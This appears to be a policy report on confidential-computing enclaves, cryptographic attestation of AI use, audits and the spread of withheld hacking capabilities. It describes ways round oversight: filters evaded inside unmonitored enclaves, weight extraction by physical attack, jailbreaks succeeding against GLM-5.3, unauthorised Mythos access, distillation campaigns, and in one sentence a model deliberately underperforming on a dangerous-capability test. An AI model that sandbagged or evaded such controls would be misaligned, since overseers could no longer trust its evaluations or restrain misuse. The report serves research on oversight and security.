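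Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that customers can choose among Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Fable available in only some regions. They can use the models for chat, programming and office work. The Turkish bank Akbank uses Claude this way for customer support and to improve its risk calculations, because local rules restrict where its data may go.

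AWS's isolation hardware, Nitro v7, keeps both AWS and Anthropic from reading what customers do. *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Amazon calls this hardware one of the reasons Anthropic allowed Claude onto customers' premises. Presumably it also keeps customers from accessing the weights.

These two products leave the developer with different amounts of control. A disconnected Gemini machine runs without Google's help. Claude runs on machines that AWS operates, and Cornelißen points out that customers still depend on both AWS and Anthropic. So although the bank has the machine in its own building, it is closer to being a customer of a hosted service.

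### Hiding weights, hiding prompts and enforcing rules

Companies promote enclaves for three purposes, one of which is to hide a model's weights from whoever owns or runs the machine. Google needs this before it can let customers run Gemini in their own buildings.

Enclaves can also hide prompts from the provider. The Canadian developer Cohere uses them for this in its Model Vault service. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish the software that runs the service, so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak customers' data. Companies want such privacy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, large companies have limited their use of advanced models because they fear for their intellectual property.

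NVIDIA's architecture is designed to protect both the developer's secrets and the customer's data by running the model in an enclave. According to NVIDIA's documents, a hosted service protects only the secrets, and open weights protect only the data. This comparison leaves out protection of the public, because a criminal who obtained such a machine would get the same privacy as a hospital.

Protecting the public requires the third purpose, enforcing rules on use. A developer could approve only software that passes every request through a filter. If the customer removed the filter, the fingerprint would change and the key service would withhold the key. Without access to the weights, the customer also couldn't fine-tune away the model's trained refusals, unless the approved software allowed fine-tuning.

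Enclaves make such rules possible but don't include them. In NVIDIA's architecture, the developer's policy mainly covers which software may run and on what hardware. The customer decides who may send requests, where the answers go and what the logs contain. A developer that wanted to forbid help with hacking would have to add that rule itself.

### Rules without anyone watching

A provider that sees neither requests nor answers can't monitor how people use its model, so any rule has to run inside the enclave. A filter there can still block a request for ransomware, but the provider won't know that anyone asked.

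This matters most when the filter fails. After Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and deployed it for everyone. If a customer finds a similar weakness in an enclave, the developer may never learn of it. The customer can also reword a forbidden request thousands of times without anyone suspending the account.

Distillation also becomes harder to detect. A hosted provider can notice a customer collecting millions of answers to train a rival model. NVIDIA promotes its architecture partly as a way for heavy users to depend less on services that charge by use, and those users could collect as many answers as their hardware can produce. The developer could build in a limit, but one low enough to prevent distillation might also make the machine much less useful to a busy hospital.

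The software inside the enclave could do some of the monitoring by keeping an encrypted record, looking for suspicious patterns across requests and stopping the model after repeated warnings. It could also send the developer a narrow signal containing no text, as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does for hosted models. A customer who can read the software's code can check that nothing else leaves the enclave.

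But a false alarm might shut down a hospital's model, and nobody at the developer could read the conversation to check whether the alarm was justified. The hospital could choose to share the conversation, although an attacker would have no reason to.

There is also a conflict over who may inspect the filter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want everyone involved to be able to audit the enclave's program, so it should contain none of the developer's secrets. The model's weights arrive separately, encrypted. A developer could deliver a filter the same way to stop customers from studying it for gaps. Customers would then have to rely on a filter they couldn't read, though the program around it could at least limit what it sent out.

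The table compares the developer's four powers. An air-gapped enclave is one on a machine with no connection to any outside network.

| Power | Hosted service | Connected enclave | Air-gapped enclave | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See | Requests and answers | Only what the approved software reports | Nothing | Nothing |
| Refuse | By filters it can watch and adjust | By filters in the approved software | By filters in the approved software | By training that users can undo |
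| Withdraw | At once | When the current key expires | Only by a limit set in advance | No |
| Correct | For everyone at once | By refusing keys to the old version | When someone brings an update to the machine | If users adopt the new version |

With an enclave, a developer keeps much more of its ability to refuse uses of the model than it would with open weights, but it loses most of its ability to see how the model is used. Air-gapping the machine also makes it harder for the developer to withdraw access. The developer might set an expiry date in advance, but the customer controls the machine's ordinary clock, so the enclave would need a protected clock or a limit on the number of requests.

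### The chip maker, the key service and the software

All of this depends on the root key in the chip. If that key leaks, someone can forge an attestation for an unprotected machine. The developer therefore has to trust the chip maker to keep its keys secret and to build hardware without serious flaws, and outsiders can't easily check either. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how NVIDIA's system works from scattered sources because public specifications were lacking.

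Intel explains that trust in a graphics chip's enclave depends on the enclave in the main processor, which controls the data passing between them. A serious flaw in either enclave could expose the model's weights.

It's also safer if the company running a service isn't the one vouching for its hardware. *OpenPcc* criticises Apple's private cloud because users who want protection from Apple have to rely on Apple's own chips and certificates. AWS similarly designs the Nitro hardware that is supposed to keep AWS out. The security firm NCC Group published a review of AWS's claims in 2023, but that was well before Nitro v7.

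The key service is another attractive target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to put it. The easiest is the cloud company's own key service, but then the company could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights, as could a thief who took over the developer's administrator account and edited the list of who may have the key. Another option, running the service on the developer's own machines, avoids this but is hard to build securely.

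The third option is to keep the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, effectively requires this for its two highest security levels, which it recommends for models with dangerous abilities. This option protects the key best, but if the model runs on a customer's premises, the key service would be there too. The developer couldn't simply switch it off, which may make the model harder to withdraw.

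Attestation also shows only which program is running. If an approved program has a bug that leaks the weights, its fingerprint will still match. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to inspect the source code, and want a build process that lets each party compile it and compare the result with the version in use. *OpenPcc* found that none of six earlier systems let an outsider do this for a complete service.

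When someone finds a bug, the developer has to fix it and remove the old version from the approved list. Otherwise, a customer could keep running the old version and use the bug to get the weights. The developer may have to choose between leaving the weights exposed for a few more days and cutting off every customer that hasn't updated.

Customers have to trust the software too. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the architecture doesn't protect customers from a malicious program supplied by the developer. A careful hospital would restrict the machine's network connections, but tighter restrictions leave the developer less able to learn about misuse.

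### Physical possession

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial enclaves. NVIDIA says its architecture doesn't protect against physical attacks or side channels, which are leaks through by-products of computing such as timing. Cohere's *Security Model* also treats both as remaining risks. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". NVIDIA's account is better evidence because the company is admitting a weakness in a product it has a commercial reason to present as secure.

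In a cloud company's data centre, customers never touch the machine and guards keep strangers out. A hospital or bank with a machine on its own premises controls the room, the power supply and the cameras, so if it wants to extract the model's weights, the person attacking the enclave may also be responsible for guarding it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, as saying that an enclave should make access difficult enough that an attack isn't "economically or logically viable". This standard works well for one hospital's records, which may not be worth an expensive laboratory attack. The weights of a leading model are worth far more, so a rival or a foreign intelligence service might be willing to spend several million dollars to get them.

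An attacker who extracted the weights from a single machine could copy them indefinitely, remove the model's refusals and publish the result. The developer would then gain nothing by refusing keys to the remaining machines. Suppose each machine has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in any year. With 20 machines, the yearly chance of at least one leak is about 2 percent. With 1,000 machines, it is about 63 percent, so the weights would probably leak even if each enclave were very secure.

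Defenders of enclaves can reply that developers don't have to send machines to everyone. Developers can vet customers, have their own technicians run the hardware, and use seals, sensors and inspections to detect tampering. A bank that opened a sealed machine would risk its contract and its reputation. Even with only 20 machines, hospitals could serve millions of patients.

This is a good argument for supplying hospitals and banks, but a weaker one when the customer is a hostile government or a company that a government can pressure. A broken seal might identify the culprit and stop further deliveries, but it can't bring back the weights. The RAND report on model weights recommends enclaves with protection against physical attack at its two highest security levels. By that standard, NVIDIA's architecture isn't sufficient on its own for a model that would be dangerous if stolen.

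Stronger hardware might change this. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranks what the field should work on, drawing on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for protecting weights came eighth. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies, though not every priority on the list would bring the company business. The ranking suggests experts think the approach is promising but unfinished.

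An enclave might not have to protect a model forever. If an open-weight model with the same abilities appears within a year, a later leak of the protected one adds little risk. But a customer can keep the encrypted file and wait for someone to break the encryption or steal the key, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later". By then the weights will have lost commercial value, but the model's abilities may still be dangerous.

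Most customers have neither the skill nor the motive to attack the hardware, so enclaves make premise 2 false for them, but not for everyone. A regulator could also use an enclave's signed statements to check which model and filter a hospital ran. The regulator would have to trust the same chips, unless a mathematical proof could replace the chip's signature.

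## Cryptographic attestation of use

Premise 3 is that whoever runs a model can do so unobserved. A stronger version adds that only total surveillance, in which someone reads every prompt or watches every computer, could change this. Usage attestation is meant to avoid both unobserved use and total surveillance. Whoever runs a model produces evidence that an outsider can check about which model ran, what rules it ran under or how much work it did. The evidence may be a mathematical proof, a compact fingerprint of the model's calculations or a statement signed by a chip.

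### What the evidence can establish

A public research funder that uses AI to help score grant applications may keep the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. A rejected applicant may then suspect that the funder used the wrong model or altered the application. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that a secure enclave sign a record of each evaluation, linking fingerprints of the application, the model and the scoring rules to the resulting score. An appeal board could then confirm that the declared model processed the right application, without revealing the rules to the applicant.

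Bicakci stresses that a valid record doesn't make the score fair or scientifically correct. Evidence about AI use in general has the same limit, because a use can comply with every recorded rule and still be harmful.

| What the evidence establishes | How the use could still do harm |
|---|---|
| An approved model ran | The user asked it for a convincing scam email |
| A filter checked the request | The filter missed the danger |
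| A particular output came from a particular input | The output is code that can test a repair or break into a system |
| The job took a certain amount of computing | A short answer about a toxin takes less computing than translating a novel |

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "computational integrity" for the assurance that an output came from running a given program on a given input. If the program fetches a weather report from a website, the evidence can show which site the report came from, but not whether the report is accurate.

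Evidence about the size and type of a job would matter most to governments that had agreed to limit training, since they would need to know whether a company was using its chips to answer requests or to train a new model. Methods for producing this evidence are at an early stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof of training that took about 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but the proof covered only 512 tokens, and a full training run processes many billions.

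### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret data it depends on. For a hosted chatbot, the statement might be that the provider's secret weights produced a particular reply to a particular prompt.

The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that it can't later match to different weights. When the model answers a request, the provider's software records the intermediate numbers, commits to those too, and expresses the calculation as equations that the numbers must satisfy. Checking every equation would take as long as running the model, so the software combines them into polynomials and the checker tests these at random points. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different polynomials of higher degree also agree at only a limited number of points. A false calculation will therefore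 almost certainly fail at a point drawn from a very large range. The software derives the points from the commitments, so the provider can't choose convenient ones and anyone can check the proof later. Random masking keeps the numbers in the proof from revealing the weights.

In 2024, a system called zkLLM could generate a proof for an answer from a model with up to 13 billion weights in less than fifteen minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds for one proof on a model with 7 billion weights.

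In November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on a single Nvidia H100 chip, but still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. The provider needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) says one commitment is enough for roughly 16 million requests.

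Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports a lower overhead for a rival system, at 41 to 50 times the time needed to run the model, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable is therefore suitable for checking hosts of open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

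FlashProve and Sable both run their proofs on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which differs slightly from what a provider normally runs. They convert the model because AI chips round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can change with the number of requests they process together, so the same prompt doesn't always give exactly the same result. Sable's version of one model with 32 billion weights chose the same next token as the original 86 percent of the time. Solberg puts the agreement for FlashProve at 91 to 93 percent. He also points out that FlashProve by default checks only one token per proof, and that it can't detect a provider cutting a reply short.

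Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that an honest provider running the ordinary model may be unable to prove its answers with the whole-number version. Song's alternative leaves the ordinary model in place and proves a random sample of its calculations, with an allowance for rounding. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the proof covers k random pieces, the chance of detecting the problem is

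1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Those settings are enough to detect a provider that uses a cheaper model for the entire reply, the kind of cheating Song expects. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the work would take about 6.6 times as much proving. The method is also unproven on large models, and one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU.

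Someone who checks a zero-knowledge proof has to trust the software, but not a chip maker. Anthropic's team used a computer to check the mathematics behind FlashProve, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, formal proofs and running code all match.

### Fingerprints that a checker can re-run

A method that needs much less computation is to keep a small fingerprint of the model's internal values as it writes each reply. A checker with the same weights can later run the prompt and reply through the model and compare the results with the fingerprint. This is faster than writing the reply because the model can process all the words at once instead of producing them one by one.

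*TOPLOC* (2025) describes a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A 1,024-token request needs about 8 kilobytes, less than a thousandth of the size of a FlashProve proof. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision and raised no false alarms. The fingerprint tolerates small rounding differences between machines. Cankaya (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted the exact outputs of several generations of Nvidia chips. If exact prediction works widely, checkers could require a perfect match, leaving no margin for a cheat to exploit.

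*INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a model with the help of computers it had no reason to trust, and used TOPLOC to check their work. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The project could save more time by checking only random batches, because contributors didn't know which ones it would check and had to do all of them properly to be sure of their reward.

The main drawback is that the checker needs the weights and the unencrypted prompt. The method works well among people who share an open-weight model, but a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI can't use it. A regulator could, if the company gave it the model and its customers' conversations. That would be a serious loss of privacy, and someone could then steal the weights from the regulator's computers too.

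### Records signed by hardware

A chip can also sign a statement of which software it is running, as an enclave does before it receives the key to a model's weights. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to filters on AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Many small developers now run agents, and their customers can't see whether an advertised filter is there. In the paper's system, a public filter runs inside an enclave and handles everything that enters or leaves the developer's private agent. The chip then signs a fingerprint of the filter program and a fingerprint of the request and reply.

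The check failed every time the researchers changed a line of the filter, a byte of the signed statement, or the reply itself. The enclave made responses about 34 percent slower on average. It also needed a larger rented computer, which cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent.

A signature on a weak filter gives customers little assurance, however. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the content filter caught only 54 percent of unsafe messages. Customers must be able to inspect the filter program, so a dishonest developer can also study it and practise getting around it. The language model that classified the messages ran on an outside service, so the signature showed only that the program had called this service, and customers had to trust the service to run the right model. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

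Signed records can also connect a model to its test results. In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues' *Attestable Audits* (2025), an auditor loads secret test questions into an enclave and the developer loads an encrypted model, so neither sees the other's material. The chip signs the score, which goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, an enclave checks that it is the one the auditor tested and signs a record linking the model, the score, the prompt and the reply. This prevents a company from having a cautious model audited and then selling a different one. It doesn't ensure that the test is good, and a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

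The prototype was slow because its enclaves couldn't use graphics chips. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 12 cents on an ordinary graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips that support enclaves to cut the overhead to about fivefold. People who distrust one manufacturer could repeat the audit on another's hardware, but then a flaw in either manufacturer's hardware could expose the model and the questions.

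Customers still need to check the signature when a host says it uses an enclave. In November 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to see whether anyone at AI hosting companies would use them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. Three companies are too few to judge the technology by. Miller explains that customers can check a host's certificate before sending a prompt, and that public logs keep the certificates so that auditors can review them later.

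The table compares the three methods.

| Method | Cost | What stays private | Whom people must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | 70 to 95 times normal chip time for FlashProve | The weights | Whoever wrote and checked the proof software |
| Fingerprint and re-run | A few kilobytes per reply, and a fast re-run of each one checked | Nothing, from the checker | The checker, with both the weights and the conversations |
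| Hardware signature | About a third more delay for a filter, and perhaps five times the cost for an audited model | The weights, the prompts and the developer's own software, if the design protects them | The chip maker, and often the cloud company |

Hardware signatures are the practical choice today for most purposes. Zero-knowledge proofs are better when the two sides don't trust the same chip maker, as might happen with rival governments, but they take so much computation that it is hard to prove every answer.

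### What a random audit catches

An auditor can check a random sample of answers instead of every one. Suppose a hosting company promises to run all requests through an approved filter and commits to a record of each one. At the end of the month, an auditor picks 1 percent of the records at random and re-checks them. The company has to commit before the draw, since otherwise it could alter the records the auditor picked.

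If the company skipped the filter n times, and the auditor recognises every violation in the sample, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The auditor's chance of catching at least one violation is about 95 percent if there are 300 violations, about 50 percent if there are 69, and only 1 percent if there is one. If the auditor recognises only half of the violations in the sample, the chance of catching any of the 300 falls to about 78 percent.

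Proving the 1 percent sample with FlashProve would increase the company's chip use by 70 to 95 percent, while re-running the sample from fingerprints could increase it by as little as 0.01 percent.

Random audits are therefore a good defence against bulk misuse. A company that sold unfiltered access to thousands of customers, or secretly replaced an approved model with a cheaper one, almost certainly could not hide it for long. But the auditor would expect to find only about three of the 300 violations, and would find them after the customers had their answers.

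A random audit is almost useless for catching a single dangerous answer. An auditor would have to check 95 percent of all requests to have a 95 percent chance of catching it, and having people read that many would come close to total surveillance. Heavy penalties help somewhat. A company that could lose a $100 million business has reason to avoid even a 1 percent chance of getting caught, because the expected loss is $1 million. Penalties probably wouldn't deter someone planning a mass killing, so the filter has to work the first time, and the audit only shows whether the company used it.

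### Machines that nobody reports

All these methods depend on the party running the model to produce the evidence. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home produces none. A company could also supply valid proofs for 900 chips and run anything on another 100 it never reported.

*Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) discusses proposals to pause AI training by checking that monitored chips only answer requests with permitted models. This would require re-running a sample of the work or using zero-knowledge proofs, as well as a way to account for undeclared computing. A regulator could compare the work a company has proved with the work that its known chips could have done. If the proofs covered only 70 percent of a data centre's capacity, the company would have to explain the rest. Finding unreported chips is a separate problem that requires controls on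 hardware.

Governments could make attestation compulsory for companies that host models or rent out large numbers of chips, and withdraw the licences of those that didn't comply. Large customers such as hospitals could also refuse to buy from a host without it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. These measures would not bind a host in a country that didn't take part.

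Extending the requirement to private computers would be far more intrusive. A government would have to know who owned every machine capable of running a powerful model and ensure that no machine ran an unapproved model offline. People would have good reason to call that total surveillance, even if no official ever read a prompt.

Supporters of attestation can reply that a proof can show compliance without revealing anything else. In principle, a hospital could keep its patients' questions and the model's answers secret while proving to a regulator that an approved model and filter had processed them all. This reply is strong where the regulator already knows about the machines, because the regulator doesn't need to read anyone's conversations. It is weaker for private computers, where the main intrusion is finding and registering the machines.

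Current systems don't keep use fully private. In Song's design, anyone checking a proof needs to see the request and the visible reply. Hiding those would require proving the filter's calculations as well as the model's, which takes more computation. Even then, the number and timing of the proofs could show how much someone used AI and when. Song adds that even a failure to produce a proof can reveal something about the hidden calculation.

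Premise 3 is therefore false for hosts that must report, because outsiders can check what they ran without watching everyone, but it still holds for a person with an unreported computer and a copy of the weights. As long as the most dangerous abilities require a data centre, reporting by hosts could cover most of the uses that governments worry about. That share will shrink as open-weight models with the same abilities become small enough to run at home.

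## How withheld capabilities spread anyway

Anthropic can refuse a request to its own model, and an enclave can stop a hospital from altering its copy, but neither affects a rival's model. Premise 4 is that people soon get the capabilities one developer withholds from them anyway. They might break into the service or use another company's model with the same ability. That company could have trained its model on the first one's answers or developed the ability independently, and it could publish the weights. The best evidence concerns hacking ability, because developers have tried hard to withhold it and governments have repeatedly measured how far it has spread.

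### Theft and unauthorised access

Someone who steals a model's weights can keep using them indefinitely, while an intruder in a hosted service can use the model only until the provider finds out. A handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Anthropic's hosted Claude Mythos Preview on the day it was announced in April 2026. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's report that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic found no evidence that the breach had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

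Neither article suggests that the group obtained the weights, although the headline uses the word "leaked". Anthropic could therefore still cut off the group's access, but only after learning of it.

David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach "was bound to happen", since thousands of people probably had access through Anthropic's partners. He also concluded that China must already have gained access. His only argument was that a random group of Discord users had done so, which makes Chinese access plausible but doesn't establish it.

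The LLaMA leak of 2023 is still the clearest case of model weights spreading despite restrictions. Theft of a leading closed model would be the most damaging way for a capability to spread, because the thief would get the best model available without training anything. There is also less public evidence of such theft than of any other route, although a careful thief would leave little.

### Distillation through hosted access

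A company distils a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger one's answers. It can also have the stronger model write practice tasks or grade the weaker model's attempts. This costs much less than finding good answers by trial and error. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distillation undermines structured access when a company secretly distils a rival's model.

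In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its outputs. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

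These figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A cap on requests per customer, one of the protections Shevlane proposed, would therefore have done little. Anthropic instead looked for the same kinds of request across many accounts. It has since tightened its identity checks, begun sharing warning signs with other companies, and started working to make Claude's answers less useful for training.

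Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and supports restrictions on selling them chips. It says their progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. However, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the rival models improved. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than 1 percent of the total.

In July the White House made a similar accusation when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. CyberScoop reported that he didn't explain how the government knew. Fable 5 was open to the public for three days in June before the suspension and returned on 1 July. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so it had less than three weeks of public access to Fable. That was enough time to collect many answers from the model, but probably not enough to account for most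 of what K3 can do.

### Independent development

Other developers can reach a withheld capability through their own research. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network designed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tested the same month, succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to show which model was better.

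OpenAI also kept its model's weights on its own servers, so the public didn't gain an uncontrolled copy. But Anthropic could no longer decide alone who had this level of hacking ability.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how falling costs let more developers catch up over time. They describe the performance p that a developer gets from spending an amount i on computing as

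p = f(i)

Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so reaching a given level of performance costs less each year and more developers can afford it (the access effect). A developer with a fixed budget can also build a better model each year (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues give examples of the access effect. Training a program to classify photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price. If so, the cost fell a little more than threefold each year.

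Suppose the cost of a given performance falls exactly threefold a year. A model that costs $100 million today will then cost, after t years,

$100 million ÷ 3ᵗ

That comes to about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and $1.2 million after four. A group with $10 million to spend on computing could afford the model after a little over two years. The rate is only illustrative, and the figures leave out salaries and failed experiments.

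The model would still cost about $58 million after six months, yet open-weight models have recently followed closed ones within about that time. Falling costs alone can't explain such a short lag. The companies catching up also have large budgets, and distillation may have helped some of them.

Meanwhile, the performance effect keeps the leaders ahead. After two years, a company that can still spend $100 million gets a better model than the one its rivals can now build for $11 million. Pilz and colleagues add that leading companies have raised their spending quickly and increasingly keep their methods secret, which widens the gap. The gap closes only where further improvement stops being useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget gives almost no advantage.

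### Open release by a rival

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people get the capability without paying to train it. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, a model with 320 billion weights. The company first tested the model for two weeks with vetted security partners, then published it under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Z.AI presented the release as help for defenders but acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

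In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld about five months earlier. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Better refusals would have made only a limited difference, because people who run the model themselves can get around them, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) pointed out about the earlier GLM-5.2.

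Moonshot said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit the model's hacking ability, and it promised to publish the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's own test on real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for the original K3.

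The rest of the training therefore added far more hacking ability than the cuts removed, as one would expect if hacking depends mostly on programming skill. Moonshot could still argue that it added little to what people could already download, since DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent by Moonshot's own count.

Few individuals can run such a model at home. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, holding them in memory would take about 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Companies and well-funded groups can run the model privately, but most other people will have to rent chips or find a host that accepts them as users.

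### How far open models lag behind

In July 2026 the UK's AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches an open-weight model with a closed model that scored about as well, then counts the months between their releases. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were candidates for the best open model at hacking when they came out.

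The institute first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does. Of these, 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

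The institute also ran the models in simulated networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

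From these results, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months. It had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full-length attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but the institute ran the open models through other hosts, so real costs may differ.

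The study probably underestimated the open models slightly, because the researchers didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them. They used fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks and consider the network results weaker evidence. A model that stops halfway through a network may lack hacking skill, or it may be bad at long projects. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. Results for hacking may not apply to biology or other fields. AISI warned that the study couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

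These figures start from each model's release date. Developers have the model for some time before then, so their own staff have a longer head start than the figures show.

### The Kimi K3 evaluation

Later that month, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading US models, though better than GLM-5.2. One test, ExploitBench, asks a model to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent. The leading US models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They also achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none.

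In the attack test The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached 11. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone gave it a way in. They called the results preliminary because they could run only a few of their usual tests on K3. They also switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer wouldn't have got the same help.

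A wide margin in scores is compatible with a lag of 4 to 7 months, because even a short lag leaves a big difference when leading models improve quickly. In the UK institute's earlier tests, Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps of The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April. K3's 17 steps in July put it slightly ahead of where the closed models had been five months before, but the best closed models had become much better in the meantime.

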